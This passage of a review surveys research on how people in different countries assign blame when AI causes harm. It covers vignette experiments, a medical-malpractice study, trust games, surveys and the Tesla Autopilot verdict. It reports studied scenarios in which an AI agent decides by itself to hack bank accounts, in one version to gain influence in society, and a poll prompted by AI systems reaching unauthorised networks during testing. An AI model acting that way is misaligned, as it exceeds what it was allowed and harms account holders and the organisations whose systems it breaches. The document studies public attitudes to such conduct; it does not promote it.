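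Participants rated responsibility, which isn't quite blame, because the outcomes could include saving lives and nobody in the simulation had obviously done wrong. They also judged their own decisions, whereas in most of the other experiments people judge a stranger.

### An AI agent that robs a bank

An AI agent can also do harm that its user never asked for. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments about a widely used AI system that hacks hundreds of bank accounts. The researchers pooled participants living in the UK and the United States, so the results provide no evidence about cultural differences, even between those two countries.

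In the basic story, a user called Henry Brown asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself that hacking a bank is the best way. Fifty participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 out of 100 and Henry 45.

The next experiment varied who made the decisions. When Henry explicitly told the AI to break into the accounts, participants blamed him far more than the AI. When the AI chose the means, they blamed the AI more. Whether it also chose the goal made almost no difference, even though in that version it robbed the bank to gain influence in society.

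A later experiment added a developer. In one version, the developer knew from tests that the AI could suggest attacks on banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had not tested the AI's security properly. The table compares the results.

| Average blame, from 0 to 100 | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for the hacking | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
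| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| AI chooses both goal and means | 49 | 73 | Not in the story |
| User asks for the hacking, developer ignored a warning | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack, developer skipped tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

When Henry had asked only for money, adding the negligent developer lowered his blame from 50 to 36 (p = 0.044). The AI's blame fell from 74 to 68, but this could be due to chance. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story affects how people judge the other humans but not how they judge the AI. When Henry had asked for the crime, the developer's presence did not reduce his blame.

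This conclusion is less secure than it sounds. The user's blame fell by 13 points and the AI's by 5, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two falls. They also compared separate experiments whose stories differed in other ways. In the story with the developer, Henry left the AI running while he went shopping, which should have made him look worse. Omitting that he wanted the money for a political campaign may have made him look better. In the first experiment, which didn't mention the campaign either, his blame was 45, only 9 points above the figure with the developer.

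The last experiment suggests a different explanation. Its story had no developer and divided the AI into a language model, which planned the hacking, and a software tool, which carried it out. Participants rated each part. Henry's blame fell to 28, even lower than with the developer, so the user's blame can fall without a second human in the story. Perhaps people blame the user less whenever they have another party to rate, although they were free to give everyone the full 100.

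Even people who blame an AI heavily seem to blame it less than they would blame a human for the same act. Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI asked for money and Henry decided to hack the bank. Participants gave Henry 94 points of blame for this decision, compared with 74 for the AI in the original story.

Unlike participants in the mine and war experiments, these participants could blame a developer. They blamed the developer most but still gave the AI 68 points. Carro and Lagnado think this counts against the responsibility gap, because people remain willing to hold humans responsible. But the developer in their story was plainly negligent, and Matthias and Sparrow never doubted that negligent programmers deserve blame. To test Matthias and Sparrow's argument, the researchers would need a story in which the developer ran every reasonable test and still could not have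 foreseen the robbery.

### When nobody knows who made the mistake

The bank robbery story makes it clear who decided what, but in a workplace this is often unknown. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, describe a human who processes loan applications with either another human or an AI. An audit finds that the team has discriminated against applicants or made some other error, but it does not establish which member was at fault. All 1,801 participants in the four experiments lived in the United States.

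Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between the two teammates. When they imagined another person working with an AI, they put the human at about 65, compared with 51 to 55 when that person worked with a colleague. They also took more responsibility themselves when they imagined an AI as their own teammate, even though they could easily have blamed it. In one experiment, the average rose from 48 to 59.

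The researchers interpret this as AI increasing the human's responsibility. But in most of their experiments, the slider ran from one team member to the other, so participants divided responsibility between the two instead of rating each separately. They may have held the human equally responsible in both teams, and the AI less responsible than a human colleague. The first experiment comes closer to a separate rating, because its slider ran from "I am not responsible" to "I am responsible", and it found the smallest effect (48 and 41, d = 0.24).

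Participants also thought that the human had more autonomy, relative to the teammate, when the teammate was an AI. In the second experiment, an AI teammate raised the human's responsibility by 12 points, and this difference in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5 of them. Participants answered questions about autonomy after assigning responsibility, which weakens this evidence. The same question order weakened the evidence about foresight in the robotaxi experiments. Nyilasy and colleagues also did not register their predictions in advance, but they found the main effect in all four experiments.

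These results are compatible with those of Carro and Lagnado, whose participants blamed the AI more than the human, if people assign blame by asking who had a choice. People treat the AI as the one that decided when they are told that it chose to rob a bank, but they assume that the human decided when they aren't told who did. The British experiments with AI "managers" and "trainees" fit this explanation too. It is unclear whether people elsewhere make the same assumption about an unexplained error. People might not in a society that expects employees to defer to the company's systems.

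### Explanations and beliefs about machines

If people guess at what happened inside an AI system, an explanation from the system might change whom they blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, tested this in three experiments with 1,153 US residents. In the first, a company's AI rejects a job applicant called Taylor. Depending on the version, the AI gives no reason, cites Taylor's lack of experience, or cites the fact that Taylor is a woman. In the other two experiments, a hospital's AI wrongly classes Taylor as a patient who can wait, and in some versions Taylor dies.

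An ordinary explanation did not change overall how much people blamed the AI, its developer or the company or hospital using it. A discriminatory explanation increased blame for the developer most and for the organisation using the AI somewhat less, but hardly affected blame for the AI. Taylor's death mainly increased blame for the hospital. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls. The developer decides how the system reaches its decisions, while the hospital decides where to use it and therefore what harm it can do.

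Blame for the AI depended mostly on whether people thought it made sense to blame a machine. The researchers sorted participants' written reasons and found that 174 of 993 participants (about 18 percent) rejected the idea. A similar share refused to judge the robot in the mine experiments. Participants' reasons and the details of the story together explained about 44 percent of the variation in blame for the AI, but only 11 percent for the developer and 8 percent for the organisation. The story details alone explained 3 percent for the AI. A close match between reasons and ratings is to be expected, because participants wrote the reasons to justify their ratings.

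The people who blamed the AI did not excuse its developer. They blamed the developer slightly more than other participants did.

Some people may blame a machine because they think it has a mind. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people recruited online about AI systems that had done something clearly wrong, such as labelling photographs of Black people as gorillas. Participants divided responsibility among four parties. On average, they gave 40 percent to the programmer, 35 to the company, 17 to the government and 8 to the AI.

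People who saw more of a mind in the AI assigned it more of the responsibility and the company less. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived mind, the AI's share rose by about 4 percentage points and the company's fell by about 3. The belief that the AI could feel emotions or had a personality mattered more than the belief that it could plan and make decisions.

These were only correlations, so Joo ran two experiments that varied how human the AI seemed. In one version of a story about a university's vaccine programme, the AI was described as a tall 30-year-old man called Tay who likes coffee, owns a dog and loves Star Wars. Across the experiments, people who saw more of a mind in the AI were more likely to blame it. All the data are from early 2022.

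Nyilasy and colleagues, by contrast, found that perceived mind did not explain why people held the human in the team more responsible. This is compatible with Joo's finding, because Joo compared AI systems that seemed more or less human, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a real human colleague. It is harder to draw a conclusion about culture. Japanese participants in the mine experiments were more ready to credit robots with feelings, but this did not explain why fewer of them refused to judge the robot.

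### The comparison nobody has made

Researchers have used the blogger story in four countries, with a full set of versions in three of them, and the drone simulation in two populations. Carro and Lagnado, Nyilasy and colleagues, Lima and colleagues, and Joo report no comparison between countries.

Research lacks a study that gives people in several countries the same story about an AI agent causing harm its user did not ask for, and has them rate separately how much they blame the AI, the developer, the deployer and the user. Earp and colleagues compared countries but asked only about the user. Agrawal and colleagues asked about most of the parties, but their AI worked under a human who made the final decision, and their participants rated responsibility rather than blame.

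To reveal a pattern difference, such an experiment would need a version in which a human assistant does what the AI does. It should also include versions with a careless developer and versions with a careful one, because only those with a careful developer test the responsibility gap. Researchers should also ask participants whether a machine can deserve blame at all, preferably before they read the story.

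A study comparing countries would have to be much larger than the existing experiments. The ratings Carro and Lagnado collected typically have a standard deviation of about 30 points. With that much variation, researchers would need about 280 people for each version of the story in each country to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two countries in how much ratings change from one version to another. Carro and Lagnado had between 50 and about 85 people for each version.

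## Doctors who follow or reject AI advice, judged in the United States and Germany

The experiments so far measured how much blame or responsibility people think someone deserves. A court hearing a malpractice claim decides a narrower question, which is whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. A juror can be angry with a doctor and still have to find that the decision met this standard.

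*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) argues that a doctor who overrules an AI system isn't automatically negligent, even if the system is right more often than the average doctor. The legal standard depends on what a human could reasonably understand and act on in the circumstances.

For *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues put the court's question to 1,202 adults in the United States, 1,358 adults in Germany and 248 German physicians in 2023 and 2024.

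### Jurors and court experts

In an American malpractice trial, each side brings its own medical experts, and a jury of laypeople usually decides which to believe. In Germany, the court appoints an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case. The researchers therefore asked the physicians to imagine being the medical expert and the laypeople in both countries to imagine being jurors, although German malpractice cases don't have juries.

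In the story, a patient called Ella has ovarian cancer, and her hospital routinely uses an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommends either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor either accepts the advice or rejects it and gives the other type of dose. The treatment harms Ella in all four versions, and participants learn that nobody disputes that the doctor's decision caused the harm. They then rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agree that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

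This measure is closer to a legal judgment than a blame rating is, because it settles causal responsibility in advance and leaves only the question a court would have to answer. But participants heard no testimony, did not deliberate and did not reach a verdict.

The researchers compared the ratings with four models of how people might judge the doctor:

- Follow AI: accepting the system's advice protects the doctor, whatever the dose.
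- Follow standard care: giving the standard dose protects the doctor, whatever the system recommended.
- Follow both: each of these helps, so accepting standard advice looks best, rejecting it looks worst, and the other two decisions fall in between.
- Discretionary: neither matters, because people defer to the doctor's judgement.

The legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen had warned that American law favours standard care and so might discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. If jurors also favour standard care, their ratings should fit the second model.

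### What the groups shared

The table shows the average ratings. The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as "60.07", evidently a misprint on a seven-point scale.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | Dose given | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | Nonstandard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
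| Nonstandard, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups rated rejecting standard advice as 0.5 to 0.7 points less reasonable than accepting it. Every average was still above the midpoint of 4, so participants leaned towards finding the doctor's decision reasonable in all cases.

A doctor who rejects standard advice does two unusual things, overruling the AI and giving a nonstandard dose. Averaging the rows in pairs separates their effects.

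| Change in the average rating | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows the AI instead of overruling it | +0.42 | +0.19 | +0.50 |
| Doctor gives the standard dose instead of a nonstandard one | +0.29 | +0.33 | +0.22 (could be chance) |

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the "follow both" model fits every group best. It fits the American adults well. The German physicians rated the two doctors who accepted the AI's advice almost identically, which seems to fit the "follow AI" model at least as well, and a sample of 248 is too small to decide between the two models. The German adults' ratings lean towards standard care instead.

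Doctors who followed the AI may have been judged more favorably partly because of hindsight. The dose always turned out badly, so a doctor who rejected the AI's advice seems to have rejected good advice, while a doctor who followed it was misled. Real jurors would also know the outcome, but a doctor choosing a dose would not.

### What "equivalent" means

When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, each group gave similar ratings to accepting and rejecting its advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, but this alone doesn't show that people judge the two decisions alike.

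The researchers therefore ran an equivalence test. They chose in advance a difference small enough to ignore, then checked whether they could rule out anything larger in either direction. Their limit was a Cohen's d of 0.5, or about 0.8 points for the American laypeople and 0.70 for the physicians. Among the laypeople, the plausible differences (the 90 percent confidence interval) ran from 0.10 points in favour of rejecting the advice to 0.36 in favour of accepting it, well within the limit. Among the physicians, they reached 0.67 points, just inside the limit.

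This limit is generous. The researchers treat the German adults' gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice as a real difference, but a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that it would also pass the equivalence test. So "equivalent" here means that any difference is at most moderate. The result does support the narrower conclusion that doctors gain little protection by rejecting unusual advice from an AI.

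The American experiment that Tacconelli and colleagues repeated has the same problem. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave the story to a representative sample of American adults in March 2020 and analysed 1,356 answers. Participants rated accepting the nonstandard advice as significantly more reasonable (5.09) than rejecting it (4.55), but the difference was only 0.31 standard deviations, so the two ratings still counted as equivalent.

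The four averages fell in the same order in both American experiments, but the differences between them shrank. In 2020, accepting standard advice scored 1.90 points higher than rejecting it (5.77 versus 3.87). By 2023 the gap was 0.71. Americans may have become less impressed by medical AI, or the change may come from differences in recruitment and question wording. The gap changed by 1.19 points within the United States, while the American and German adults in the newer study differed by only 0.20.

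### Separating country from profession

The German adults help to separate the effect of country from that of medical training. If the researchers had compared only American laypeople with German physicians, who are closest to the people who decide such cases, they could not have told which of the two explained a difference.

Averaged over all four versions, the German physicians rated the doctor's decision 0.67 points more reasonable than the American adults did. Germans are probably not more lenient in general, because the German adults were slightly stricter than the Americans (by 0.19 points). Physicians may judge a colleague more leniently, or know better how often careful doctors disagree about a dose. They also imagined being experts rather than jurors.

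These are differences in level, and the pattern is less clear. German adults gave the doctor about 0.25 points less credit for following the AI than American adults did (p = 0.05), but German physicians gave about as much as the American adults. A country difference and a professional difference may therefore partly cancel out in a comparison of American adults with German physicians. The evidence for this is weak, because the result for the German adults is borderline and the gap between them and the German physicians could easily be chance (p is about 0.14 by a rough calculation).

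If the country difference is real, it might be related to a result from Kneer and Christen's war experiment. Participants judged an AI pilot less morally responsible than a human pilot, and this gap was larger in Germany than in the United States, although that difference was not statistically significant either. People who see an AI as less of a responsible agent may also think that its advice excuses a doctor less, but nobody has tested this connection.

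Without a sample of American physicians, we can't tell whether American doctors are as lenient as German ones. The German physicians all came from four academic hospitals and took part unpaid out of professional interest, so they may not resemble the experts whom courts appoint. The researchers excluded 48 percent of the Americans, 41 percent of the German adults and 36 percent of the physicians because they did not finish or failed attention checks.

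Every version included the AI, so the experiment can't show whether using AI makes a doctor look better or worse than deciding without it. Participants also judged only the doctor, so they couldn't say that the hospital should not have adopted the system or that its developer should pay for the harm.

### Doctor, hospital or developer

Surveys have asked about the other parties, but few put the same question to comparable people in different countries. Grosek, Štivić and colleagues (2024) come closest to doing so in *Ethical attitudes and perspectives of AI use in medicine*. In 2023 they gave researchers and teachers at medical schools in Croatia and Slovenia a translated questionnaire, after checking its wording with back-translation and interviews. In Slovenia, 64.7 percent agreed that a doctor who makes a mistake because of an AI tool's advice should be liable, compared with 48.1 percent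 in Croatia. Respondents in Slovenia were also more likely to agree that, for the sake of technological progress, AI companies should not be liable for medical errors (14.8 percent, compared with 6.3 percent in Croatia).

Both answers suggest that the Slovenians put more of the burden on doctors. They were less likely than the Croatians to say that most areas of healthcare can benefit from AI, so they weren't simply agreeing with every statement. But only 28 percent of the people invited in Slovenia and 15 percent in Croatia took part, and neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the questionnaire's 41 statements. None of the theories about individualism, hierarchy or animism obviously predicts a difference between these neighbouring countries.

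Other surveys seem to differ far more. *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence* (Hantel, Walsh and colleagues, 2024) surveyed cancer doctors in the United States. *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry* (Mihut, Pantea and colleagues, 2026) surveyed dentists, lawyers, forensic physicians and other healthcare stakeholders in Romania. *Endoscopist and Patients' Values and Preferences on Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy* (Ahmad, de Groof and colleagues, 2026), written for the World Endoscopy Organization, surveyed endoscopists from several continents and members of the public, whom it calls patients, recruited equally from six continents.

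| Respondents | Answers allowed | Doctor | Hospital or institution | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US oncologists, 2022–2023 | Several | 47.1% | 43.1% | 90.7% |
| Romanian professionals and stakeholders, 2025–2026 | Several | 77.4% | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| Endoscopists from several continents, 2023 | One | 56.3% | 7.8% | 22.2% |
| "Patients" from six continents, 2023 | One | 45.3% | 31.6% | 18.0% |

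In the first two rows, Americans blamed the developer and Romanians the doctor, but this may not reflect a cultural difference because the surveys asked different questions. The oncologists answered one about "medico-legal problems" associated with AI in general, while the Romanians answered one about an incorrect diagnosis that a clinician had made with AI. The respondents also had different jobs, and answers varied by job even among the Romanians, where 45.7 percent of the legal professionals held the institution responsible, compared with 20.1 percent of the dental professionals.

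Results also depend heavily on how many parties respondents can choose. *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia* (2026) offered combinations of parties. 38 percent of the junior doctors chose the clinician alone, and 86 percent chose the clinician either alone or with someone else. A survey that allowed only one party would have hidden this difference. In *Preparing future dentists for artificial intelligence* (2026), most of the Chinese dental students surveyed chose shared responsibility among developers, doctors and medical organisations. That doesn't show that Chinese students are more inclined to divide responsibility than people who weren't given this option.

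Small changes in wording also change people's answers. In Ahmad and colleagues' survey, 92.3 percent of the "patients" agreed that the physician should always remain responsible for the decision, but only 45.3 percent chose the endoscopist when asked who should be liable for an error. The endoscopists' version of the second question used "responsible" instead of "liable", which might account for some of the difference between the two groups. Similarly, more than 80 percent of participants in *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care* held the mental health professional responsible for an error made with AI. When asked who was responsible for ensuring that the program was safe, the largest group (45.8 percent) chose the company that made it.

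Survey results can differ as much within a country as between countries. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* compares two studies with participants from a similar country of origin. In one, 85 percent were concerned about accountability for AI's mistakes, compared with 19 percent in the other. The second group was much more familiar with AI, which may partly explain the difference.

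Hwang, Hejazian and colleagues (2025), in *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, reviewed 115 surveys of physicians and trainees and found little data on liability and no consensus about who should bear it. A study in Oman pointed towards liability shared by doctors and manufacturers, an international survey towards liability for doctors, and an Australian study towards liability for hospitals. A single large survey could show how much of this variation is due to differences between countries. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, asked 13,806 patients in 43 countries the same questions about trust, diagnosis and preferences, but did not ask who should be held responsible for an error.

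## Evidence from games, surveys and real accidents

In most of the experiments so far, people judged hypothetical harm, and being harsh or lenient had no consequences for them. Games played for money, opinion polls and real crashes can help check these results. But most of this evidence concerns something slightly different from blame, and little of it comes from asking people in different countries the same question.

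### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues compared how people in Japan and the United States treat an AI partner when money is at stake. Their clearest evidence comes from the two-player Trust game. The first player can end the game, which gives each player 30 points, or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player.

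Participants knew whether the other player was a human or an AI. The researchers told them that the AI was being developed to be sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, much as people are. The AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same position.

A second player who takes the 100 points can't claim self-defence, because the first player has already cooperated. In the study's other game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time, so someone may refuse to cooperate only because they fear the other player will cheat.

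| Share who cooperated | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI | United States, with a human | United States, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

When an AI trusted them, 66 percent of the American participants took everything, compared with 44 percent of the Japanese. The gap between human and AI partners was 41 percentage points in the United States and 10 in Japan. This difference between the countries was statistically significant (p = 0.006) and remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, religiosity and experience with game theory or economics. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the difference went the same way, but among participants who expected their partner to cooperate, it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33).

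Karpus and colleagues overstate their result when they write in their abstract that the exploitation of AI is absent in Japan. The Japanese participants also cooperated somewhat less with the AI than with humans in the Trust game, and the researchers calculated that they had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. It is safer to conclude that the Japanese participants exploited the AI less than the Americans did, not that they treated it like a person. LMU Munich's press release, *Philosophy*, extends the result to Europe, although everyone in this experiment was in Japan or the United States.

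The American figures also come from an earlier study, while the Japanese participants played in the summer of 2021. In the mine experiments, a gap between the countries shrank once researchers tested both together. Researchers should check the difference in the Trust game the same way, preferably with people who have since got used to chatbots.

### Why guilt towards a machine isn't blame

After the game, participants rated their emotions from 0 to 6. Among those who had exploited an AI, Japanese participants reported more guilt than Americans (averages of 2.5 and 0.7). The Americans felt guiltier about exploiting a human (1.5), while the Japanese participants felt about as guilty in either case. The Japanese participants were as ready as the Americans to report extreme emotions when both players had cooperated, so a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale probably doesn't explain their answers.

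The difference in pattern is weaker for guilt than for behaviour. It was significant before adjustment for age, gender and the other background variables (p = 0.031), but not after (p = 0.072).

In this game the human does the wrong and the machine is the possible victim, whereas people who blame an AI treat it as the wrongdoer. Philosophers call a being that others can wrong a moral patient, and a being that can be responsible for wrongdoing a moral agent. A baby is a patient but not an agent. Many people treat a company in roughly the opposite way, blaming it without supposing that it has feelings to hurt. So someone could feel guilty about cheating an AI and still find it absurd to blame one.

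Feeling guilty about hurting an AI may be indirectly connected to holding it responsible. People who feel this guilt already believe the AI has something like the capacity to suffer, which Sparrow considers necessary for responsibility. Karpus and colleagues suggest something similar, citing the finding that Japanese people are more willing than Americans to believe that robots have emotions and to judge robots morally. But they call this explanation speculative, and the mine experiments gave little support for it.

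The researchers offer two other explanations. Japanese participants may worry more about their reputation, even in front of a machine, or they may be more likely to imagine that a human benefits from the AI's points. Neither explanation requires participants to care about the machine. The points benefited nobody in the experiment, but a real delivery robot or shopping agent works for a person or company, so cheating it means cheating them.

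The Japanese result may not hold elsewhere in East Asia. Karpus and colleagues mention research in which people in China considered it more acceptable to mistreat an automated vehicle than a human-driven one, which is closer to the American results.

In the same experiment, Karpus and colleagues asked participants how angry they felt, including first players whose partner had taken everything, but they focused their analysis on the players who exploited their partners. Anger at an AI that abuses one's trust is much closer to blame than guilt is, so analysing these answers could reveal more about blame. The existing data would not settle the matter, since the AI betrayed only about 27 first players in Japan and 20 in the United States, by a rough calculation from the published rates. A larger experiment could also let betrayed players pay to punish their partner, which would test Danaher's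 premise that people want retribution.

### What international surveys ask

The big international surveys about AI mostly ask who should prevent harm. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports how much people in 25 countries trust their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* also covers who people in different countries think should regulate it. Someone who wants a strict regulator may still blame the user when something goes wrong, so these answers don't show whom people would blame.

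The polling company YouGov surveyed more than 18,000 consumers in 17 markets after incidents such as one in which an airline's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that was not available. Asked who should be most to blame when a chatbot gives inaccurate information, 54 percent chose "the company using the chatbot" (the deployer) and 26 percent chose "the developer of the company's chatbot". Three percent chose the customer, and 3 percent thought nobody was to blame.

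YouGov also asked whether companies should generally be responsible for incorrect information that a chatbot gives on their behalf. Agreement was highest in Great Britain (81 percent), Australia (80), Hong Kong (78) and Canada (76), and lower in Germany (64), India (63) and France (57). This large difference between countries may not be specific to how people judge AI. YouGov asked the same question about information on a company's website, and some of those figures are available for comparison.

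| Share who would hold the company responsible | Chatbot | Website | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 81% | 88% | 7 points |
| United States | 74% | 79% | 5 points |
| France | 57% | 67% | 10 points |
| All 17 markets | 71% | 79% | 8 points |

British respondents were 24 percentage points more likely than French ones to hold a company responsible for its chatbot, but they were also 21 points more likely to hold it responsible for its website. Only the 3-point difference could have anything to do with AI, and with about 1,000 people per market, it could be chance. The other 21 points may arise because the French are more forgiving of companies, or less inclined to agree with statements in a survey.

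The ranking doesn't fit the theories about culture well either. Respondents in Hong Kong answered much like Australians and Canadians, and Indians answered much like Germans. In the drone simulation, Indian participants held the AI's seller and programmer more responsible than mostly Western participants did. In this survey, Indians were less likely than average to hold the company responsible. However, the company in the survey used AI to talk to customers, while the one in the simulation sold the AI.

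The type of harm can affect blame more than the country does. EMARKETER's *AI agents gain traction in ecommerce, driven by Gen Zers and millennials* cites a YouGov survey in which 36 percent of Americans held the consumer responsible for an AI agent's unwanted purchase and 33 percent held the company offering the AI responsible. YouGov describes the AI company as the top choice among likely adopters of such agents, so the 36 percent may combine several answers or come from a different group. Either way, the share is far larger than the 3 percent who blamed the customer for a chatbot's mistake. This makes sense, because someone with a shopping agent has chosen the system and told it to do something, while a customer who asks an airline's chatbot a question has done neither.

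After reports that AI systems had gained unauthorised access to the internet and to other organisations' computers during internal testing, YouGov asked the British public who bore the most responsibility for such incidents. With no outside user to choose, 56 percent named the company that built and deployed the system. Another 14 percent named the individual researchers or engineers, 8 percent the government or regulators, and 7 percent the company whose systems the AI had breached. The poll covers only one country, and its leading answer doesn't show whether people blamed the company for building the system or for deploying it. Still, it is among the few polls about harm an AI system caused without anyone asking for it, and most respondents held a human organisation responsible.

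Open Roboethics Institute's *Changing Roles and Responsibilities*, a 2017 survey project with the Korea Transport Institute, directly compared two countries. In it, 1,252 Americans and 500 South Koreans read about Sam, who installs a stranger's unofficial software patch in his partly automated car. The next day the car's emergency braking fails and it hits a truck. Respondents answered the question "Who should pay for the damages from the accident?" Opinions in both countries were spread over all the options, but respondents put more of the burden on Sam and his insurance company than on the manufacturer or the stranger who wrote the patch.

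This question asks about liability, so the answers are only weak evidence about blame. People expect an insurer to pay for accidents it did nothing to cause. The story also doesn't specify whether the patch was connected to the braking failure. At most, the answers show no sign of the sharp division between the two countries that one might expect from a contrast between individualists and collectivists.

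### Public comments on the Tempe crash

Vignettes leave out most of what people learn about a real accident, such as the television show on Vasquez's phone. Alongside their vignette experiment, Zhai and colleagues analysed public comments on the Tempe crash. The commenters held both the test driver and the car's manufacturer responsible, but the driver more so. The researchers contrast this with the criminal case, in which only Vasquez faced charges.

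"Manufacturer" is an awkward category here, since a commenter who blames "the car company" could mean either Volvo or Uber.

Commenters gave conflicting reasons. Some thought anyone sitting in a self-driving car will become bored and stop paying attention, so Vasquez's lapse was to be expected. Others thought she could have kept her eyes on the road and chose not to. Yet the same distinction made no significant difference in Zhai and colleagues' vignettes. Perhaps people first decide whom to blame and then pick the explanation that fits. Or the facts of the real case may have mattered more than a sentence in a vignette, since Vasquez was streaming a television show, which is hard to describe as ordinary boredom.

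Like the experiments, the comments show that people can blame a human and a company at once. But the comments are poor evidence of how common each view is. People who comment on a news story usually have strong opinions, and they read one another's comments and may know the case only from headlines. To compare countries, researchers would have to collect comments on the same crash in several languages and check what the local press had reported.

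### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver assistance on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

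In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami had to divide responsibility, much as participants do in some of the experiments. It assigned 67 percent to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla had argued that no driver assistance system of this kind could have prevented the crash.

Tesla owes about $243 million, even though the jury assigned it the smaller share of responsibility. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's third is about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee will not pay his share of the compensation because he had settled separately with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant (The Express Tribune, 2025).

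The jury could consistently hold the driver, McGee, primarily responsible and still award punitive damages against Tesla, because a company can contribute less to a crash than a reckless driver and still deserve severe criticism for its own conduct. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) treats the two judgements as contradictory, since punitive damages are meant to punish wrongdoing. But jurors had no opportunity to punish McGee, so the award doesn't show that they thought Tesla behaved worse than he did.

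According to U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), a brief supporting Tesla, the plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three more technologies:

- a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot;
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention;
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

The first two would have restrained the driver without improving the car's driving. The jury accepted this argument and so held Tesla partly responsible for letting McGee be careless. By contrast, participants in the Dutch experiment about distracted drivers shifted no blame to the manufacturer.

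The difference may be partly due to what the jurors knew. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* points out that they saw internal company evidence and heard how Tesla had marketed Autopilot. In Electrek's view, McGee thought he could look for his phone because Tesla's marketing had led him to trust the system too much. The Chamber argues in its brief that he was pressing the accelerator himself, that the risk of driving while distracted is obvious, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. A short vignette rarely includes either side of this dispute.

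Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the case as pending. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages.

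It is hard to identify a single American response in these cases. A Florida jury and judge held Tesla liable for the Key Largo crash, but the state's attorney general wants the judgment thrown out. The contrast with Tempe is even sharper. In both crashes, an American driver was looking away while an automated system was on. The Tempe driver was convicted and the company never faced charges, while Tesla owes $243 million over Key Largo. The outcomes probably differed because a prosecutor decided one case and a civil jury the other. If one of the crashes had happened in Japan, the difference could easily have been attributed to culture.

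News coverage can also contribute to differences in blame. People who first read about Vasquez's television show, or about Tesla's marketing, already have a person or company in mind to blame. To test whether people in two countries would judge the same crash differently, researchers would have to give both groups the same account, without naming the company or the country.

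## How far the country comparisons can be trusted

It is hard to give people in two countries the same account of a crash, because the account and the questions usually have to be translated. Even with a perfect translation, differences in how people use the rating scale and in who takes part can look like a cultural difference in blame, or hide one.

### Words for blame

Even in English, the meanings of "responsibility" are hard to keep apart. An entry on the word from the University of Pittsburgh describes it as overlapping with duty, accountability and the capacity to be culpable.

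The usual Japanese translation of "responsibility" is *sekinin*. *Concept of Responsibility and Determinants of Responsibility Judgment in the Japanese Context* (Hagiwara, 1992) distinguishes two main uses of the word: the duties that come with a person's position, and the blame or sanctions people assign when something goes wrong. So someone asked about a company president's *sekinin* may answer partly about the duties of the job.

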